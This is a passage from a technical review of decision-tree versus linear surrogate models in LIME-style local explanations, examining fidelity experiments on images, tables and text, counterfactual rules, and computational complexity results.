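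In LIME's usual procedure, the other cases in a leaf are artificial copies, so they are less informative than they seem. A reader who wants comparable real cases has to run real data through the tree.

What-if answers also need care, because a leaf's average can differ from the black box's output for a specific edit, as in the kidney-stone message. For text and images, *LIMETREE* addresses this by replacing each leaf's average with the black box's output for the copy in that leaf with the fewest features removed. The leaf without "kidney" and "pain" would then show 0.89 instead of 0.66. The 0.89 is exact for deleting only those two words, but it generally fits the other copies in the leaf less well.

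A user can also test a what-if question directly on the black box. When Sokol and Flach covered only the ball, the network predicted "golden retriever" with 97% probability.

For counterfactuals they grew a complete tree, with one leaf for each of the 256 combinations of eight segments. They asked what would change the prediction to "golden retriever" with the ball still visible. The smallest change was to cover three other segments, which gave that class a probability of 54%. The answer is exact, but any search through the network's outputs for the 256 combinations would have found it, so we can learn little from this example about the value of a small tree.

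### Rules and contrasts from a local tree

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else, such as why a bank refused a loan rather than granting it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research from the social sciences, calls the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. It reports that most authors in the field regard all why-questions as contrastive, even when the foil is unstated. In a classification tree, the fact and the foil lie in different leaves, and their paths differ by a short list of conditions.

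*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses this in LORE, a method for tabular data. LORE first builds a neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm. Starting from identical copies of the instance, the algorithm swaps feature values between copies, replaces some at random, and keeps the copies that score best. A copy scores higher the closer it is to the instance, and it gains a point if the black box assigns it the target class. The algorithm runs once with the instance's own class as the target and once with the other class, so both are equally represented among the 1,000 or so copies.

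LORE then fits a tree to the black box's labels using C4.5, a relative of CART that can split a categorical column into more than two branches. The conditions along the instance's path form the rule that explains the decision. To find counterfactuals, LORE checks every path that leads to the other class, counts the conditions the instance fails, and keeps the paths with the fewest.

Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application is refused. The path rule is: if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse. Four paths lead to approval:

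| Path to approval | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 |
| Age above 25, income at most 1,500, other job | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE reports the first two. The applicant would need an income above 900 or a different job.

Counting failed conditions treats a small raise and a change of career as equal, and ignores whether a change is possible. In an example from a data set on criminal defendants, one of LORE's counterfactuals for a "high risk" label changes the defendant's race. That could help an auditor looking for discrimination, but the defendant cannot act on it. A counterfactual read from the tree also may not hold for the black box, which gave the class the tree predicted in only about 59% of the cases that Guidotti and colleagues tested. One query to the black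 box is enough to check each counterfactual.

*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the foil, which is the second most likely class if the user doesn't name one. The method labels the copies as foil or not foil according to the black box, weights them by closeness, and fits a tree. It then finds the leaf that holds the instance and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil, counting the splits between them. It removes the conditions that both paths share and reports the rest of the foil's path, merging conditions on the same feature. On the loan tree this would give only "income above 900", because the nearest foil leaf is next to the applicant's own.

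These explanations are short, averaging 1.33 conditions over three data sets with 4 to 13 features, and between 1.3 and 1.7 when the black box was a neural network. Some were empty because the tree showed no difference between fact and foil. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the nearest foil leaf may also hold few copies or classify them badly. They suggest a search that favours more accurate leaves, though this would make the explanations longer.

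Their printed example seems to contain an error that a lay reader could not notice. The program's explanation for why an iris is Setosa and not Versicolor is that a Versicolor would have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. But in the Iris data set, every Setosa has petals narrower than 0.8 cm and every Versicolor has wider ones, so the petal condition is reversed.

Guidotti and colleagues claim that rules of this kind are easier to understand than LIME's weights, but they did not test this with readers. Unlike weights, a rule also does not show how much each condition contributes.

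### Importance without direction

The usual importance score for a tree, called Gini importance, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the error. In the depth-2 tree for "not good", the split on "not" removes 0.25 of the total squared error of 0.35, and the two splits on "good" remove 0.10, so "not" scores 71% and "good" scores 29%. These scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a word raises or lowers the output. No single sign would be right for "good", because whether it raises or lowers the output depends on "not".

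Tilia, the tree-based version of LIME by Li and colleagues, adds signs to the importance scores afterwards. Scores for the predicted class stay positive, and scores for every other class become negative. The program then reduces them to two levels per sign, depending on whether a score lies above or below the median size. This makes the output look like LIME's, but all the features of a class share one sign. If a network classified "slow but brilliant" as positive, any importance that "slow" had would count in favour of the positive class, even if the word had lowered that class's probability. The output therefore doesn't show evidence against the prediction, which a linear surrogate shows directly.

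The tree itself shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. On the path for "not good", the average output starts at 0.45, falls to 0.20 once "not" is present, and falls to 0.10 once "good" is also present. The steps of −0.25 and −0.10 are signed contributions for this sentence, and adding them to the starting value gives the tree's prediction. They depend on the order of the splits, but they are more informative than a sign that is the same for every feature.

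### Conditions the prediction does not need

A path rule can include conditions that make no difference, such as "age at most 25" in LORE's loan example. None of the four paths to approval applies to a clerk who earns 900 or less, whatever the clerk's age. The applicant could wrongly conclude from the age condition that being older would help.

Paths in decision trees often contain a condition that can be dropped without changing the predicted class. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) reports how often this happened in trees trained with two programs on a wide range of public data sets. On average, 32% of paths had such a condition in the first program's trees, which had a depth of 6 or less, and 47% did in the second program's trees, which were often deeper. Trees built to be as small and accurate as possible have the same problem. In published examples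 of these trees, between 55% and 75% of paths were affected, according to *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022).

For some functions, every exact tree has paths with more conditions than the prediction needs. Suppose the class is 1 if at least one of *m* features is present. Any exact tree has to test the features in some order, so it has a path on which the first *m* − 1 are absent and the last is present. The rule for that path has *m* conditions, although the last one alone guarantees the class. A linear classifier represents the same function with *m* equal weights and a threshold.

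The algorithm in the 2020 paper removes the surplus conditions one at a time, checking that the remaining ones still rule out every path to another class. This took at most 0.4 seconds per tree for the shallower set. The shortened rule is guaranteed to hold for the tree but not for the black box.

These results concern predicted classes, but many tree surrogates predict a probability. In the "not good" tree, the presence of "not" is enough to determine the negative label, so the condition on "good" is needed only to explain the probability.

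### How hard the questions are to compute

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about a single prediction. The models take features that are either present or absent and return one of two classes. The results for trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, which generalise trees by letting branches rejoin. "Polynomial" in the table means that an algorithm exists whose running time grows no faster than a power of the model's size.

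| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features to change for a different class? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the class? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, believed harder still |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the rest give class 1? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

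The second question is which features form a minimum sufficient reason. For a linear classifier, a program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the class, then keep the strongest until the others cannot overturn the result. Features in a tree cannot be ranked this way because a feature's effect depends on the branch. The third question belongs to #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. In a tree, each leaf fixes some features and lets the others vary, so the program can add up the counts for the leaves. For a linear classifier, it has to count how many combinations of weights have a sum above a threshold.

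Both hard cases have easier versions. Izza and colleagues show that a program can quickly find a set of conditions from which none can be dropped. Guaranteeing that no smaller set exists is hard. For linear classifiers, Barceló and colleagues show that counting is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, and that approximating the count well is also fast in general. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to a model's overall behaviour.

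The results provide little direct evidence about human readers, because they describe how the worst case grows with the size of the model, while a surrogate that a person can read is tiny. With ten features there are only 1,024 combinations, and a computer can quickly try them all for any of the three questions. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. The algorithms may be more relevant to human readers than the complexity classes. A person can rank a few weights and add them up by hand, whereas finding the shortest sufficient reason in a tree means checking a path against every path to another class. Experiments would be needed to show whether people find the first task easier.

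### Comparing sizes

The number of weights that correspond to a tree of a given depth depends on what one counts in the tree, such as leaves or splits. A full tree of depth 3 has 8 leaves and 7 splits, and one of depth 5 has 32 leaves and 31 splits.

| What is counted | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on one path | 3 weights | 5 weights |
| Predictions in all the leaves | 7 weights and an intercept | 31 weights and an intercept |
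| Leaf predictions and split thresholds, for numerical columns | 14 weights and an intercept | 62 weights and an intercept |

The first row is the fair comparison for a reader who sees only the path rule. The last two rows apply to a reader who sees the whole tree, and they are upper limits because real trees are often smaller than full ones.

*LIMETREE* puts trees and linear models on a common complexity scale, but a tree's score depends on whether depth or leaves are counted. With eight features, a full tree of depth 3 scores 3/8, or 0.38, by depth and 8/256, or 0.03, by leaves. The first score equals that of a linear model with three weights, and the second is lower than that of a model with one. This difference also matters for the fidelity results, because *LIMETREE* compares full linear models with trees limited to two-thirds of the maximum depth. With nine features, such a tree can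 have 64 leaves, while the linear model has nine weights and an intercept.

Sokol and Flach reply that a tree's size matters only to readers who look at the tree or its rules. Counterfactuals and what-if answers stay short however large the tree is, and software can show a long rule about an image as a picture with some segments covered. Their argument is reasonable if a program extracts the answers, but the reader then depends on the program, and the tree itself no longer has to be readable.

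## Fidelity experiments on images

For images, linear and tree surrogates both take as input a binary vector that records which segments are visible and which are covered. A single binary feature always has a linear effect, so if a linear surrogate uses every segment, any remaining error must come from interactions, where covering one segment changes the effect of covering another. Fidelity experiments on images therefore measure how strongly segments interact in a network's output and how large a tree must be to capture those interactions.

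### Tree-LIME, scored at a single point

Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, replaced LIME's linear model with a CART regression tree and called this Tree-LIME. Their program starts with a tree of depth 1 and increases the depth until the error is within a set bound. The error is the difference between the network's output and the tree's output for the original image, with every segment visible. They compared these trees with LIME's usual linear surrogates, whose features are selected by lasso, on one photograph, using Google's Inception network as the black box.

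| Class | Inception | Linear surrogate | Linear error | Tree surrogate | Tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lamp | 0.479 | 0.626 | 0.148 | 0.431 | 0.048 |
| Studio couch | 0.420 | 0.681 | 0.261 | 0.468 | 0.048 |
| Pillow | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The linear surrogates are far off for the first two classes, which together receive a "probability" of 1.31. This is probably because a typical copy lacks about half of the segments, so the original image lies at the edge of the data and the surrogates have to extrapolate to it. If the network's output levels off as more segments become visible, the extrapolation overshoots.

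However, the scoring favours the tree. Shi and colleagues chose each tree's depth using the same error they then reported, but did not tune the linear surrogate comparably. The two larger tree errors are both just under 0.05, which is consistent with a bound of 0.05, though the paper does not give its value. A tree that keeps growing will eventually pass any such test, because the original image will have a leaf to itself. A linear surrogate could also pass if the program fixed its intercept to match the network at the original image. Even a constant equal to the network's output, which explains nothing, would have zero error there.

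Errors at the instance therefore can't show how well either surrogate matches the network in the neighbourhood. The only other case with errors for both surrogates is a handwritten seven classified by a random forest, where the tree's error was 0 and the linear surrogate's was 0.053. The study does show, for one image, that a tree with four leaves can come within 0.05 of the network's probability when a linear surrogate misses by 0.26.

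### LIMEtree's method and guarantees

LIMEtree, the method that *LIMETREE* describes, fits one tree to several classes at once. Each leaf of this multi-output regression tree holds a list of averages, one per class, and all the classes share the same splits. The loss is a weighted squared error summed over the set of explained classes, *C*:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g)=\frac{1}{\sum_{z'}\pi_x(z)}\sum_{z'}\pi_x(z)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c\in C}\bigl(f_c(z)-g_c(z')\bigr)^2$$

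Here *f*_c and *g*_c are the network's and the tree's outputs for class *c*, and *m* is 1 for a single class and 2 for more than one. Dividing by 2 keeps the loss between 0 and 1, because the squared errors add up to 2 when the network puts all its probability on one class and the tree puts it all on another. A class whose probability hardly varies has little influence on the splits.

In one variant, the relabelled tree, each leaf is labelled with the network's output for the copy of the image that covers only the segments the path requires. In the depth-2 tree for the photograph of a dog and a tennis ball, the leaf for "ball covered, dog's face covered" contains 64 of the 256 possible combinations of covered and uncovered segments. Its new label is the network's output when only those two segments are covered.

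Sokol and Flach prove a lemma about this variant, which they call structural fidelity. If each row of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one image, the relabelled tree agrees with the network on one copy per leaf, because each leaf's label is by definition the network's output on that copy. A rule or counterfactual taken from the tree is then exact for that copy.

The proof does not depend on how CART chose the splits. A tree that split on random segments would also satisfy the lemma, so the guarantee is no evidence that a tree has found the segments that matter. For the depth-2 tree, the guarantee covers only 4 of the 256 combinations. Relabelling a leaf, by replacing its average ȳ with a label *v*, adds (*v* − ȳ)² to the mean squared error over the whole leaf.

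A corollary extends the guarantee to every copy if the tree is large enough. With *d* segments there are 2^*d* combinations, and a complete tree, which tests every segment on every path, has 2^*d* leaves. Each combination therefore has its own leaf, so the tree reproduces all of the network's outputs exactly.

### Results for three pretrained networks

Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree on far more images than Shi and colleagues did, and they scored it over the whole neighbourhood. The black boxes were Inception v3 on 1,659 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet on 9,714 small images from CIFAR-10, and a RepVGG network on 9,665 from CIFAR-100. Sokol and Flach divided each image into segments with a standard algorithm and covered segments by making them black. They ran the network on every combination of segments, so the fits don't depend on random sampling. They also turned off LIME's feature selection,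 so the linear surrogate had a weight for every segment and fit as well as it could.

The table gives the average loss for the class to which the network assigned the highest probability. Depth is expressed as a fraction of the maximum depth, which equals the number of segments.

| Network and images | Linear surrogate | Tree at 66% of full depth | Relabelled tree at 75% of full depth |
|---|---|---|---|
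| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.0367 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0734 | 0.0217 | 0.0277 |
| RepVGG, CIFAR-100 | 0.0333 | 0.0059 | 0.0066 |

The ordinary tree's loss is 3.4 to 6.1 times smaller than the linear surrogate's. For the second and third most likely classes, it is about 3 to 5 times smaller. The square root of the loss gives the typical error in probability, which on ImageNet is 0.19 for the linear surrogate and 0.08 for the tree. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.27 for the linear surrogate and 0.15 for the tree.

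*LIMETREE* reports these losses rather than R², but they set an upper limit on it. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the linear surrogate's average R² was at most 0.85 on ImageNet and 0.71 on CIFAR-10, and probably lower on both.

Fitting three classes with one tree seems to have reduced fidelity very little. The shared tree's average loss on the top class was the same, to the precision reported, as that of a tree fitted to the top class alone. The tree also had a lower loss than the linear surrogate on all three classes together, but this is not separate evidence, because the linear surrogate's joint loss is half the sum of its three single-class losses.

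A linear surrogate's errors here come only from interactions, so the results show that segments interact considerably in these networks' outputs. If eight segments had contributed equally and independently, the ranking would have been reversed, at least with equal weights on the copies. The linear surrogate would have been exact, and a tree of depth 5 would have left three eighths of the variance unexplained.

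Some of the interaction may come from the softmax, because Sokol and Flach fitted probabilities. Fitting the logarithm of a probability ratio instead might have narrowed the gap. They also filled covered segments only with black, so the size of the gap could differ with another filling.

### How large the better trees are

Sokol and Flach conclude that their trees are more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity. They measure a tree's complexity by its depth, and counting its leaves instead gives a different impression.

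With eight segments, two thirds of full depth is 5.3, which allows a tree of depth 5. Such a tree can have 32 leaves, while the linear surrogate has eight weights and an intercept. Each leaf would cover eight of the 256 combinations on average. For *d* segments, the tree can have roughly 2^(2*d*/3) leaves, so each added segment multiplies the allowed number of leaves by about 1.6 but adds one weight to the linear surrogate.

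| Segments | Weights and intercept | Depth allowed | Leaves allowed | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 32 | 256 |
| 12 | 13 | 8 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 15 | 16 | 10 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Few people would read a tree with 32 leaves, let alone 256. In Sokol and Flach's pilot user study, participants struggled to extract explanations by hand from a tree over just three segments.

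A tree with many leaves fits better than a linear model even when there is no pattern to find. Suppose the network's outputs for the 256 combinations were random numbers and the combinations were weighted equally. The linear surrogate would have an expected R² of 8/255, or 0.03, and a full depth-5 tree with arbitrary splits would have 31/255, or 0.12. CART would do somewhat better because it searches for good splits. This advantage is much too small to explain losses that differ by a factor of three to six, so the trees found real structure.

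It is less clear that the structure required a tree. Eight segments form 28 pairs, so a linear model with a weight for every segment and every pair has 37 parameters, counting the intercept, which is close to the tree's 32 leaf values. This model can represent any interaction between two segments, as the extra term did for "not" and "good". Sokol and Flach did not test such a model, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of using a tree from the benefit of using more parameters.

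### Perfect fidelity and short answers

Complete trees had a loss of exactly 0 on all three sets of images. The corollary guarantees this, so we learn nothing about the networks from it. For eight segments, the complete tree stores 256 recorded outputs, one in each leaf. Following eight answers down to a leaf is the same as finding a row in a lookup table, so the tree summarises nothing. A linear model with a term for every combination of segments would also have 256 numbers and be exact. Sokol and Flach say that a complete tree can be thought of as "extreme overfitting".

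The photograph of the dog and the tennis ball supports their reply that counterfactuals and what-if answers stay short however large the tree is. The network predicts "tennis ball" when only the ball and any one of three other segments are kept, with a probability of 97%, 92% or 51% depending on the segment.

Another of the answers is more surprising. Covering the ball alone changes the prediction to "golden retriever" with a probability of 97%. Covering one more segment, which shows part of the dog, brings back "tennis ball" at 94%, even though the ball's own segment is still covered. (Neighbouring segments do seem to contain a few of the ball's pixels.)

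Neither small surrogate shows this. In the 2024 preprint of *LIMETREE*, LIME's four largest weights for "tennis ball" range from 0.71 for the ball down to 0.10, and the extra segment is not among them, so its weight is at most about 0.10 in either direction. But when the ball is already covered, also covering that segment raises the probability of "tennis ball" by at least 0.91. The depth-2 tree misses the effect too, because it has no split on that segment.

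So the reply is right that a very large tree can yield short, exact and informative answers. As with the earlier counterfactual, though, searching the 256 recorded outputs would give the same answers without the tree. This is a good argument for trying every combination when there are few segments, but it doesn't help us decide which small model a person should read.

It also depends on keeping the number of segments low. Eight segments take 256 runs of the network, fewer than LIME's default of 1,000 for images, but 20 segments would take more than a million. The dog photograph had only eight because, according to an intermediate version of *LIMETREE*, a user had chosen smaller segments to merge.

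### Where the guarantees fail: tables

Sokol and Flach ran the same comparison on two tabular data sets. The black box was a logistic regression for Wine, which has 13 features, and a neural network for Forest Covertypes, which has 54. They drew 10,000 samples around each row. The surrogates' inputs were ones and zeros marking whether each value fell into the same quartile bin as the original. Many different rows therefore have the same inputs, which violates the condition behind both guarantees. The losses are again for the most likely class.

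| Data and black box | Linear surrogate | Tree at 66% of full depth | Complete tree | Complete tree, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.554 |
| Forest Covertypes, neural network | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.456 |

Even the complete trees are inexact, because a leaf gives one prediction for rows with different outputs. Relabelling raises the loss of both trees above that of predicting 0.5 for every copy, which would be at most 0.25. The output for a single row is a poor substitute for the average over all the rows in its leaf.

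The ordinary trees again have a much lower loss than the linear surrogates. This is true even on Wine, where the black box is a logistic regression and so close to ideal for a linear surrogate. Binning probably removes that advantage, because the surrogate no longer receives the numerical values to which the logistic regression applies its weights.

The trees' size is an even bigger problem here than it was for images. A tree limited to two thirds of full depth can have 256 leaves on Wine. On Forest Covertypes, it can have a depth of 36 and more than 68 billion leaves, although there are only 10,000 copies. Such a loose limit hardly restricts the tree, which probably explains why its loss is the same as the complete tree's.

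## Fidelity experiments on tabular data and text

In a table with numerical columns, a linear surrogate can miss a single column's curved or threshold effect, as well as interactions between columns. The black boxes in experiments on tables are also more varied, and many are random forests or other models whose output changes in steps. The theory predicts that tree surrogates will fit such models better than linear ones, so results on them may not hold for neural networks.

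### Neural networks on tables

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022), in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, found linear surrogates more faithful than trees. They explained small neural networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 30 units each. Their method built on ALIME, a variant of LIME that measures closeness with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a row into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the row from it. They drew 10,000 artificial rows from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the training data. For each row to be explained, they kept the artificial rows nearest to it in compressed form, weighted them by closeness, and fitted either a logistic regression (the linear surrogate) or a CART tree. They called the tree version tree-ALIME.

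They scored each surrogate by label agreement, the share of test rows to which the surrogate and the network gave the same class. On the three smaller data sets, they varied the number of artificial rows, and the table gives each surrogate's best result. On Adult, a census data set about income, they used 1,000 artificial rows throughout.

| Data set | Rows explained | Linear surrogate | Tree surrogate |
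|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 114 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| Hepatitis | 31 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Liver patients | 117 | 0.949 | 0.821 |
| Adult | 1,000 | 0.794 | 0.789 |

The gap on Adult is five people in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The gap on liver patients is 15 people out of 117. More artificial rows helped the linear surrogate on all three smaller data sets but did not reliably help the tree, and on hepatitis the tree's agreement fell. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh suspect that the trees overfitted. The trees were certainly not small. On the breast cancer data they used about 25 of the 30 features on average, which takes at least 25 splits. (The depth limit of 5 in this study applied to the trees shown to human readers.)

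In their abstract, Ranjbar and Safabakhsh claim significant results for tree-ALIME on local fidelity, but they write in their conclusion that the linear model outperforms the tree on this measure. Their numbers support the latter claim.

Label agreement is a weak test, though, because a surrogate can score well on it without explaining anything. About 76% of the people in Adult belong to the lower income group, so a surrogate that always predicted "lower" would probably agree with the network about as often as either of these surrogates did. The liver network was right 71.35% of the time, but 416 of the 583 people in its data set, also about 71%, are liver patients. The network was therefore no more accurate than a rule that classifies everyone as a patient, and it may have learned little more than that rule.

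The choice of linear surrogate also matters here. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability in the same way as the last step of a two-class network, so it can match the curve that this step introduces, which LIME's usual ridge regression on probabilities cannot do.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared LIME's ridge-style linear regression with a CART regression tree on eight data sets, as baselines for their own method. The black box was always a neural network with four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. They averaged R² over the rows they explained, and the results mostly favour trees.

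| Data set | Task | Features | Linear R² | CART R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | classification | 30 | 0.527 | 0.686 |
| Iris | classification | 4 | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| Wine | classification | 13 | 0.321 | 0.395 |
| Digits | classification | 64 | 0.243 | 0.440 |
| Covertype | classification | 54 | 0.362 | 0.556 |
| California Housing | regression | 8 | 0.297 | 0.890 |
| Diabetes | regression | 10 | 0.886 | 0.562 |
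| Ames Housing | regression | 80 | 0.865 | 0.506 |

The tree is ahead of the linear surrogate on six of the eight datasets. Its lead on Wine is smaller than the spread that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report for either surrogate, but the other five leads are substantial, as are its two losses, on Diabetes and Ames Housing. On those two datasets, the linear surrogate reproduces almost 90% of the variance in the network's output, so the output is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, and sums of many features are the worst case for a tree.

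The tree does better on all five classification tasks, while the linear surrogate does better on two of the three regression tasks. One possible reason is that a classifier's probabilities pass through the softmax, which is nonlinear, and a regression network has no such step. Another is that these classifiers were large for their data. The network has more than 170,000 weights, and Iris has 150 rows. A network that separates its training classes perfectly tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1 with narrow transitions between them, and a tree fits that shape well. Both explanations are guesses, since there are only three regression tasks.

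Contrary to the pattern, the tree's fidelity exceeds the linear model's by the widest margin on California Housing. Two of the data set's eight features are latitude and longitude, and house prices do not rise or fall steadily with either. Eshbaugh's linear surrogates also fitted networks for this data set poorly in places, although each surrogate covered a whole group of districts.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do not state the depth of their trees, so we cannot tell whether a person could have read the trees that scored well. This omission seriously limits the study's use for comparing readable explanations.

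They also measured fidelity as they added hidden layers to the network. They report that both surrogates got worse, with the linear R² often below 0.2 from three hidden layers on, while the tree did slightly better at first and then levelled off or fell. This fits poorly with their main results table, where every network has four hidden layers but no linear R² is below 0.24.

Another of their results shows that a count of wins can depend as much on the way of sampling as on the choice of surrogate. They tested GLIME, a LIME variant that keeps the linear surrogate but draws its copies close to the original instead of weighting distant ones down. GLIME had a higher R² than the CART surrogate with LIME's usual copies on six of the eight data sets, including Breast Cancer (0.825 against 0.686). The two scores come from different copies, so this doesn't mean that a linear model would beat a tree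 on the same ones.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (July 2026) tests linear surrogates, but no decision trees, on two neural networks for energy systems. One network detects faults in a power system from six current and voltage readings, with 99% accuracy. The other predicts the energy use of buildings and explains 67% of its variance. The linear surrogates matched the first network well and the second poorly, but the paper reports this only in words, without a score. Its fidelity scores of 1.00 and 0.998 are for SHAP, a different explanation method. They measure whether SHAP's contributions add up to the network's output, which they do by design, apart from approximation error.

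The non-linear effect of building type, which the study gives as the reason for the poor match, cannot fully explain it. The network receives the type as four present/absent columns, so if each copy has exactly one type, a linear surrogate can fit any effect of type alone with one weight per column. The misfit must involve something else, such as an interaction between type and floor area, or copies that belong to two types or none. A tree could represent the interaction by splitting on type and then on floor area, but nobody has tested whether a tree would fit this network better.

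### Random forests and other step-shaped black boxes

The most extensive evidence for tree surrogates on tabular data comes from Tilia, the tree-based version of LIME by Li and colleagues. They trained a random forest on each of eight public data sets and explained up to 30 test rows per data set, repeating each explanation with five random seeds. The table gives R² on the altered copies produced by LIME's standard sampling. For Iris and Glass, which have more than two classes, the figures are averages over the classes.

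| Data set | Features | Linear R² | Tree R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Phoneme | 5 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Glass | 9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Fri_c4 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Tecator | 124 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Clean1 | 168 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

(The Diabetes data here are not the ones Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used. These are for classifying people as diabetic or not, while the others are for predicting how the disease progresses.)

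The tree has a higher R² than the linear model on every data set, both under LIME and under S-LIME, a variant that adds copies until the explanation settles. Li and colleagues count 42 improvements in 42 comparisons, one for each class under each method. However, six of the eight data sets have only two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so both classes have the same R². This leaves 30 distinct results, all of which favour the tree, by an average of 0.32 under LIME.

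The size of the trees is again unclear, because Li and colleagues call them shallow but do not report which depths between 2 and 10 their cross-validation chose. The tree and the linear surrogate may also have had different inputs. Li and colleagues ran LIME in its default configuration, which normally includes quartile binning, but let the tree split on raw values. If the linear surrogate was fitted only to the binned values, some of the tree's gain comes from better inputs. This would matter most on data sets with few features, such as Phoneme.

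The gains shrink or vanish under three other variants of LIME, probably for reasons that differ between the variants. As a result, the tree improves R² in only 57 of all 105 comparisons.

BayLIME replaces ridge regression with a Bayesian version. Replacing that Bayesian regression with a tree improved R² in 12 of 21 comparisons, and only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that BayLIME's prior knowledge dominates the surrogate. But the prior is part of the Bayesian regression, so replacing the regression with a tree should remove it. According to Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, BayLIME samples and weights its copies exactly as LIME does. A tree should therefore score about as well under BayLIME as under LIME. On Phoneme, however, the tree scored 0.21 under BayLIME and 0.78 under LIME. The linear surrogate also scored 0.21 under LIME.

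The DLIME results are similarly odd. DLIME uses a cluster of real training rows near the instance instead of random copies, and its tree and linear scores differ by at most 0.01 in all 21 comparisons. Two such different models would rarely agree so closely. One explanation for both patterns is that the tree never replaced the linear model in these runs. If so, the BayLIME and DLIME comparisons provide no evidence for or against trees, and the count of 57 out of 105 means little.

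The results under CALIME look like a real comparison of the two surrogates, and the tree usually fits worse. CALIME generates copies that respect estimated causal relations between the features. The linear surrogate's R² was 0.94 on Diabetes and 0.84 on Tecator, while the tree's was 0.76 and 0.64. Across the 21 classes, the tree improved on the linear surrogate only twice, both times on Glass. So even when the black box is a forest, a linear surrogate can fit better than a tree if the copies are generated differently. Li and colleagues argue that structured sampling makes the copies less diverse and leaves less for a flexible surrogate to capture. They also state that Tilia has the highest fidelity for all 21 classes, but in their own results CALIME with its linear surrogate scores best on Diabetes and Fri_c4.

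Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene found even larger gains in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, where they explained classifiers that sort network traffic into harmless traffic and various attacks. Their four black boxes were a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They drew 5,000 copies from each of five probability distributions and fitted a ridge regression, a CART tree or a random forest as the surrogate. With three of the distributions, the CART tree had an R² of about 1.00 on all four black boxes. The ridge regression's R² sometimes fell below 0.20, and it was 0.047 for the boosted trees with normally distributed copies.

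All four black boxes are piecewise constant. The first three consist of trees, and the fourth, a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a vote among three training rows, can change its output only in jumps. The study includes no neural network or other smooth model. It explains only three rows of data, one from each of three classes, with 30 repetitions per row in each setting.

An R² of 1.00 also may not measure fidelity at all. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene give no depth limit for the surrogate tree. By default, a regression tree in scikit-learn keeps splitting until every leaf holds copies with the same output, so it perfectly reproduces the outputs of the copies it was fitted to, whatever the black box is. The random forest surrogate's scores suggest that this happened, since it reached only about 0.85 in some settings where the single tree reached 1.00. A forest usually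 predicts better than a single tree on new copies, but an unrestricted single tree does better on the copies used for fitting, because each tree in a forest normally sees only a random sample of them.

Two older studies also found that trees have an advantage when the black box is a random forest. Guidotti and colleagues report that LIME did considerably worse than LORE on random forests in particular. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) reports that LORE and a second tree-based method both beat LIME on three data sets, also explaining a random forest. In both studies, the methods differ in how they generate their copies as well as in the surrogate they use.

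### Text

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh also explained XLNet, a large neural language model, which they had trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. For each of 100 reviews, they produced 100 altered versions by deleting, inserting or swapping words, or replacing them with synonyms and antonyms, whereas LIME only deletes words. They weighted each version by how similar its meaning was to the original, according to another language model. The linear surrogate agreed with XLNet on 93 of the 100 reviews and the tree on 92.

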